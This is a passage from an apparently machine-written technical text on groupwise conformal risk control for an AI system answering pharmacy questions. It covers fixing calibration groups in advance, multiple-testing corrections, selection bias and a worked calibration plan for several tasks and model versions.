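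For a group that is both rare and dangerous, reviewing every case may be better than setting a separate threshold. If credentials make up 1% of fields, asking the user to confirm every credential adds a check to only 1% of fields and needs no calibration labels.

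## Why the groups must be fixed in advance

The groupwise proof takes the group labels as given and shuffles the cases within each group, which works only if shuffling leaves the groups unchanged. If the pharmacy draws its groups after seeing which calibration answers were wrong, the groups depend on whether those answers were wrong but not on whether the next one is, so the next case is no longer exchangeable with the rest of its group.

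### What a plan contains

The pharmacy has to settle five things before anyone sees the calibration losses.

- *The assignment rule* puts each case in a group. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, describe such a rule for a detector of watermarks in AI-written text. Their groups, which they call cells, can combine the generator and detector versions, the language, the text's length and the amount of editing expected.
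- *The budgets* are each group's α and, for a joint certificate, its share of δ.
- *The minimum group size* is the number of labels below which a group gets no threshold of its own. Salem and colleagues use 30. That doesn't make a group usable, because a joint 95% certificate for five groups with 10% budgets needs at least 44 error-free cases in each.
- *The fallback* applies to groups below the minimum and to cases that the rule cannot place.
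- *The triggers* are the events that start a recalibration. Without them, an operator can recalibrate whenever a threshold is inconvenient and stop at one that isn't.

### Certifying the luckiest of 20 groups

Suppose the pharmacy sorts its questions into 20 drug classes and checks 50 answers in each. The true error rate is 10% in every class. The chance that a given class shows at most one error is

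0.9⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹ = 3.4%,

and the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − 0.966²⁰, or about 50%.

One error in 50 answers gives a 95% upper bound of 9.1% on the error rate. If the pharmacy picks the class beforehand, it gets a false bound in only 3.4% of samples. If it looks at all 20 classes and certifies the best one, it gets a false bound half the time. The next 50 answers in that class would contain five errors on average, a rate of 10%.

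A Bonferroni correction allows each class at most a 0.25% chance of being wrongly certified. Fifty answers without an error are then too few to certify that a class's error rate is at most 10%, because a class with a 10% error rate would produce them 0.5% of the time. Each class needs at least 57 error-free answers.

Redrawing group boundaries can do more harm than choosing among fixed groups. Suppose a pharmacist notices that seven of the nine wrong answers mention blood thinners or antifungals, sends those topics to manual review, and recalibrates on the remaining cases. Only two known errors are left, so the threshold rises. But some of the seven may have shared a topic by chance, and errors on other topics will continue. By excluding enough topics, the pharmacist could remove every known error from the calibration data.

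*Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) bounds the gap between a learned group's measured coverage and its true coverage. With N calibration cases, m of them in the group, the bound grows roughly as √(R log N / m). R is the VC dimension of the family of grouping rules, the largest number of cases that the rules can divide in every possible way. A more flexible family of rules therefore needs larger groups for the same bound.

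### Choosing the group after seeing the score

Even properly calibrated groups lose their guarantee if someone chooses a new case's group after seeing its score. Delbianco and colleagues warn against choosing a favourable group this way, and they would merge small groups before calibration begins.

Suppose the pharmacy has five cells, each with 99 labels, a 10% budget, and the same distribution of cases, so that their thresholds differ only by chance. A new question could plausibly go in any of them. Someone who sees its score and then picks a cell that accepts it is in effect using the highest of the five thresholds. If the calibration sets are independent and the model is wrong well over 10% of the time, this raises the expected loss to nearly 14%.

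The damage is greater when the cells really differ. In a simulation, Delbianco and colleagues set their detector to miss at most 10% of watermarked texts. They then replaced 15% of the words or word fragments in each text and scored the edited texts against a cell calibrated on unedited text. The detector wrongly reported "watermark not supported" for 80% to 99.8% of the edited texts. The amount of editing in a disputed text may be unknown, so a person free to choose the cell afterwards could often determine the verdict. Delbianco and colleagues' remedy is to make the amount of editing part of the cell's definition and to report texts outside every cell as inconclusive.

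### Six hard cases

Fixing the groups in advance is the simplest way to meet a slightly weaker condition. According to *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the field, a case's category may depend on the other cases but not on their order. The cases remain symmetric if someone given all n + 1 of them, including the new case's verdict, could work out the groups without knowing which case is new.

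Suppose the pharmacy divides questions into thirds by risk score. Cut-offs from older data or from all n + 1 scores pass the test. Cut-offs from the calibration scores alone narrowly fail, because the score at each cut-off belongs to a calibration case, so the new case can never have the highest score in the low or middle group. If such a group has m calibration cases and no scores are tied, the new case is equally likely to hold any of the lowest m ranks among the m + 1 cases, and its expected loss is at most α(m + 1)/m. With m = 33 and a budget of α = 10%, this bound is 10.3%.

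The failure can be larger when fitted thresholds define the groups. In the tree that Salem and colleagues use, a parent group handles only the questions its subgroups leave unanswered, and the subgroups' thresholds are fitted on the same calibration data. Using separate data for each level restores exchangeability, but with L levels each gets only about 1/L of the labels. Their default version does not split the data, and the guarantee they prove for it includes an added slack, which averaged below 0.01 but reached 0.34 in the worst case on a small dataset.

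Merging rare groups by count can fail at the boundary, even though counts contain no losses. Suppose the pharmacy pools every ward that has fewer than nine calibration cases. If a ward has nine cases in the pile, which includes the new case, the pharmacy pools that ward only when the new case is one of the nine, because that leaves eight for calibration. A new case in the pool then always comes from that ward or another small one, so it is not an exchangeable draw from the whole pool. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* pools its rare roles by calibration counts, so it has the same small flaw. Counting the new case too, or using counts from past traffic, fixes this. Merging by loss fails outright, because joining a small ward to whichever neighbour has the fewest errors favours neighbours that were lucky.

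When a model predicts the groups, symmetry holds if the developers trained the model on other data and the pharmacy applies it to calibration cases and new cases alike. It fails if the pharmacy uses recorded ages for the calibration cases and predicted ages for new ones. Even when symmetry holds, the guarantee is for the predicted group. Octadion and colleagues found that the mistakes that matter are mainly those that place a minority case in a majority group, because the case then gets too small a prediction set. The reverse mistake only enlarges the set. A more accurate predictor didn't always help. Worst-group coverage moved by more than two percentage points in a test of one predictor with an AUROC of 0.999, but in no test of the weakest predictor, which had an AUROC of 0.945.

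Grouping cases by their true label preserves symmetry because the label is a property of the case, and the theorem of Aldirawi and Guo covers such groups. In practice, though, nobody knows the new case's label when the system needs a threshold. Prediction sets avoid this problem by testing each candidate label, as in the sketch experiment. The pharmacy's gate can use the lowest threshold among the groups the case might belong to.

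Aldirawi and Guo say that changing a group's budget after the counts are known needs a separate argument, conditional on the counts. The groupwise proof provides one for CRC because it treats the list of group labels as known, and a budget that depends only on that list stays the same when cases within a group are swapped. So if the pharmacy finds only 60 labels for a group and raises its budget from 1% to 2%, the 2% guarantee holds. But the original promise of 1% no longer applies, and the pharmacy should tell the hospital. The proof does not cover a budget chosen after seeing the losses.

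A rule written in advance might assign any unforeseen generator version to the group of its closest predecessor. The guarantee would then fail even though the rule is symmetric, because the new version's answers are not exchangeable with the old ones. The new version needs its own group, which starts with no labels and so gives no automatic answers at first.

### Using groups found in the data

The most direct way to use groups discovered in the data is to set aside some labelled examples for finding them. With 300 labelled questions, the pharmacy could study 100 freely, write down the groups, and then calibrate on the other 200.

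*Self-Organized Conformal Prediction* (Berthier, Shokry and colleagues, 2026) finds groups without using labels. Its algorithm arranges similar training inputs into the cells of a grid, then sets the threshold for each new case from the calibration cases in its cell. The guarantee is then exact for each cell. If the threshold also uses cases from neighbouring cells, the guarantee weakens by a term that measures how much the cells' score distributions differ.

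Before seeing any calibration scores, Berthier and colleagues used the training counts from two small datasets to enlarge the neighbourhoods until each was expected to contain at least 19 calibration cases. When they cut the calibration sets to 20 cases, the original neighbourhoods gave unlimited prediction ranges for 90% of new cases in one dataset and 83% in the other. The enlarged neighbourhoods gave no unlimited ranges, but only because they had grown to include all the data.

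Across ten datasets, using groups instead of a single threshold reduced the distance from the 90% coverage target by an average of 14.8%, while the outputs grew by 3.0%. The distance is averaged over 25 regions defined by a separate clustering. The gain may be modest because inputs that look alike don't always have similar errors.

If the pharmacy searches and certifies on the same labels, it can correct for every group it considered. Suppose it records ten yes-or-no properties of each question and defines each group by requiring "yes", requiring "no" or ignoring each property. That makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible groups. If the pharmacy divides the failure allowance equally among them, a 95% certificate for a 10% budget takes 133 error-free cases in a group, compared with 29 for one group chosen beforehand. The number of cases required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so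 a wide search can be practical if the groups are large. But the pharmacy has to include the groups it examined and dropped in the count.

A third approach makes the search part of the calibration. Zhou and Sesia (2024), in *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups*, look for the attribute, such as sex or age band, that contains the group with the lowest coverage.

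1. Pretend that the new case has a particular label, and add it to the calibration set.
2. For each case in the enlarged set, build a prediction set from all the others and record whether it misses the label.
3. Find the highest miss rate among the groups that each attribute defines. Select the attribute with the worst group if a statistical test finds that group's miss rate above the target, and otherwise select none.
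4. Build a prediction set from the calibration cases that share the new case's value of the selected attribute.
5. Repeat for every possible label, and output the union of all these sets and the ordinary prediction set.

When the pretended label is the true one, the search treats all n + 1 cases alike and passes the pile test. The true label is unknown, but the union always includes the set built for it. The pharmacy's gate would try only two labels, good and bad, and use the lowest threshold instead of the union.

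Zhou and Sesia tested their attribute-selection method on simulated patients with six possible diagnoses, where a tenth of the patients were harder to diagnose. For that group, ordinary prediction sets missed the correct diagnosis too often. Calibrating separately for every combination of attributes made the sets too large to be informative. Their method achieved adequate coverage for the group with sets not much larger than the ordinary ones, although with small samples it sometimes failed to select the right attribute. Its groupwise guarantee applies only to groups defined by the selected attribute, so the sets may still miss the correct diagnosis too often in other groups.

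Xu and colleagues extend the search to groups that no single attribute defines, such as "White women or Black men". A neural network learns which groups are poorly covered, and the output is again a union of sets. They state the same kind of guarantee, but their algorithm learns the groups from the calibration cases without including the new case, so Zhou and Sesia's symmetry argument doesn't directly apply. The method still tends to be conservative, because the search targets poor coverage and taking the union can only enlarge the set.

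Two methods handle other kinds of selection. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) gives coverage for new cases that a data-dependent rule has singled out, such as the week's most urgent questions. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) lets an operator choose among several prediction methods that already have guarantees for the same groups. The choice must be *stable*, meaning it depends only weakly on the data, with the limit set by two numbers, η and τ. Each method must then start with an error budget of (α − τ)e^(−η), which is 8.1% when α = 0.10, τ = 0.01 and η = 0.1.

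### Does advance choice freeze ignorance?

The pharmacy may not know at first that its model is bad at questions about herbal supplements. If its plan groups questions by age and ward, the thresholds will never reflect that weakness, however many supplement questions the model gets wrong. Requiring the operator to ignore what the labels show seems to put the proof ahead of patients' safety.

The plan doesn't have to last, though. It fixes the groups for one round of calibration, and the labels from that round can suggest groups for the next, which the pharmacy then calibrates with fresh labels. Nor does the pharmacy have to wait before acting on a discovery. The answered-and-wrong loss never rises when a threshold falls, so the pharmacy can lower the threshold for supplement questions, or stop answering them, at any time and for any reason without losing its guarantee. Only loosening has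 to wait for new data. (For selective risk, tightening needs fresh evidence too.)

This answers most of the objection, but patients still bear the errors until someone notices the pattern, and collecting enough labels for a rare group may take years. Random checks and an ongoing search for groups with high error rates shorten that time, but a better statistical guarantee for the groups already listed does not.

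### Which group does a case belong to?

A question about a child's dose of a blood thinner, asked at night, belongs to several groups at once. The system's loss might be 10% over all questions, 50% for questions about children and 4% for questions asked at night. All three figures can be correct, but none is the only correct risk for this question. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, because the probability we assign to a single case depends on the class we put it in, and there may be no single right class. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those that don't define it as a frequency.

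Groupwise calibration involves the same choice. *Universally consistent predictive distributions* (2017) describes a grouping rule as a way to determine the "comparison class" for a new observation. The proof works for any fixed grouping, even an arbitrary one, so the pharmacy would get a valid guarantee for both groups if it sorted questions by whether they contain an even number of letters.

Each further split of a class leaves fewer labels, so making the class as narrow as possible doesn't solve the problem. *Conformal Prediction* explains that with continuous inputs and finite data, no method can guarantee coverage at every exact input without further assumptions, unless its prediction ranges are generally infinite.

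The hospital therefore has to choose its groups on other grounds. Questions about children's doses should have a separate threshold because errors there do more harm, the model may well be worse at them, and staff can recognise them before seeing an answer. The number of letters in a question would be a poor basis for groups, even though staff could count them in advance, because it has nothing to do with harm or with how often the model is wrong.

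### A plan for two tasks and three versions

Suppose the pharmacy's system will answer drug questions and draft discharge instructions. It will run on the current model, a smaller backup for busy hours, and the vendor's next release, which the pharmacy can test before launch. The two tasks and three model versions make six cells. The hospital wants 95% confidence that every cell's answered-and-wrong loss is within budget.

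The plan divides the 5% failure allowance into eight shares, one for each cell and two in reserve for a version that nobody expects.

| | Drug questions | Discharge instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | 3 | 3 |
| Risk budget | 10% | 5% |
| Failure allowance per cell | 0.625% | 0.625% |
| Minimum labels per cell | 49 | 99 |
| Planned labels per cell | 200 | 400 |
| Losses allowed at the planned size | 9 | 9 |

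In each cell, the pharmacy ranks the bad outputs by score and sets the threshold just below the tenth. Keeping two shares in reserve makes little difference, because with six shares instead of eight, the question cells would allow ten losses and the instruction cells would still allow nine.

The six cells need 1,800 judgements but only 1,200 inputs, because the current model and the next release can process the same 200 questions and 400 discharge cases. The backup needs its own sample from busy hours, when staff may ask shorter or more urgent questions.

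The rest of the plan covers what happens when something doesn't fit:

- A cell below its minimum gives no automatic outputs. It does not borrow another version's threshold, and the pharmacy does not pool versions, because their shares of the traffic change from hour to hour.
- A request that combines both tasks counts in both cells and gets the lower threshold. Pharmacists handle any request that fits neither task.
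- A change to the model, prompt template, decoding settings, score or labelling rules closes every affected cell until the pharmacy has recalibrated it.
- Pharmacists also check a random sample of cases in each cell and run the betting test for a loss above budget. An alarm at a capital of 120, instead of 20, keeps the chance of any false alarm across the six cells at 5%.

If the vendor switches the backup to an unannounced version, the software detects the unknown version number and sends that version's work to pharmacists, while the other four cells continue as before. The pharmacy labels 200 questions and 400 sets of instructions from the new version and uses the two reserved shares to certify the new version's cells. If there were a second unexpected change, no reserved shares would be left, so the pharmacy would have to accept a higher overall chance of failure or start a new plan with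 fresh labels for every cell.
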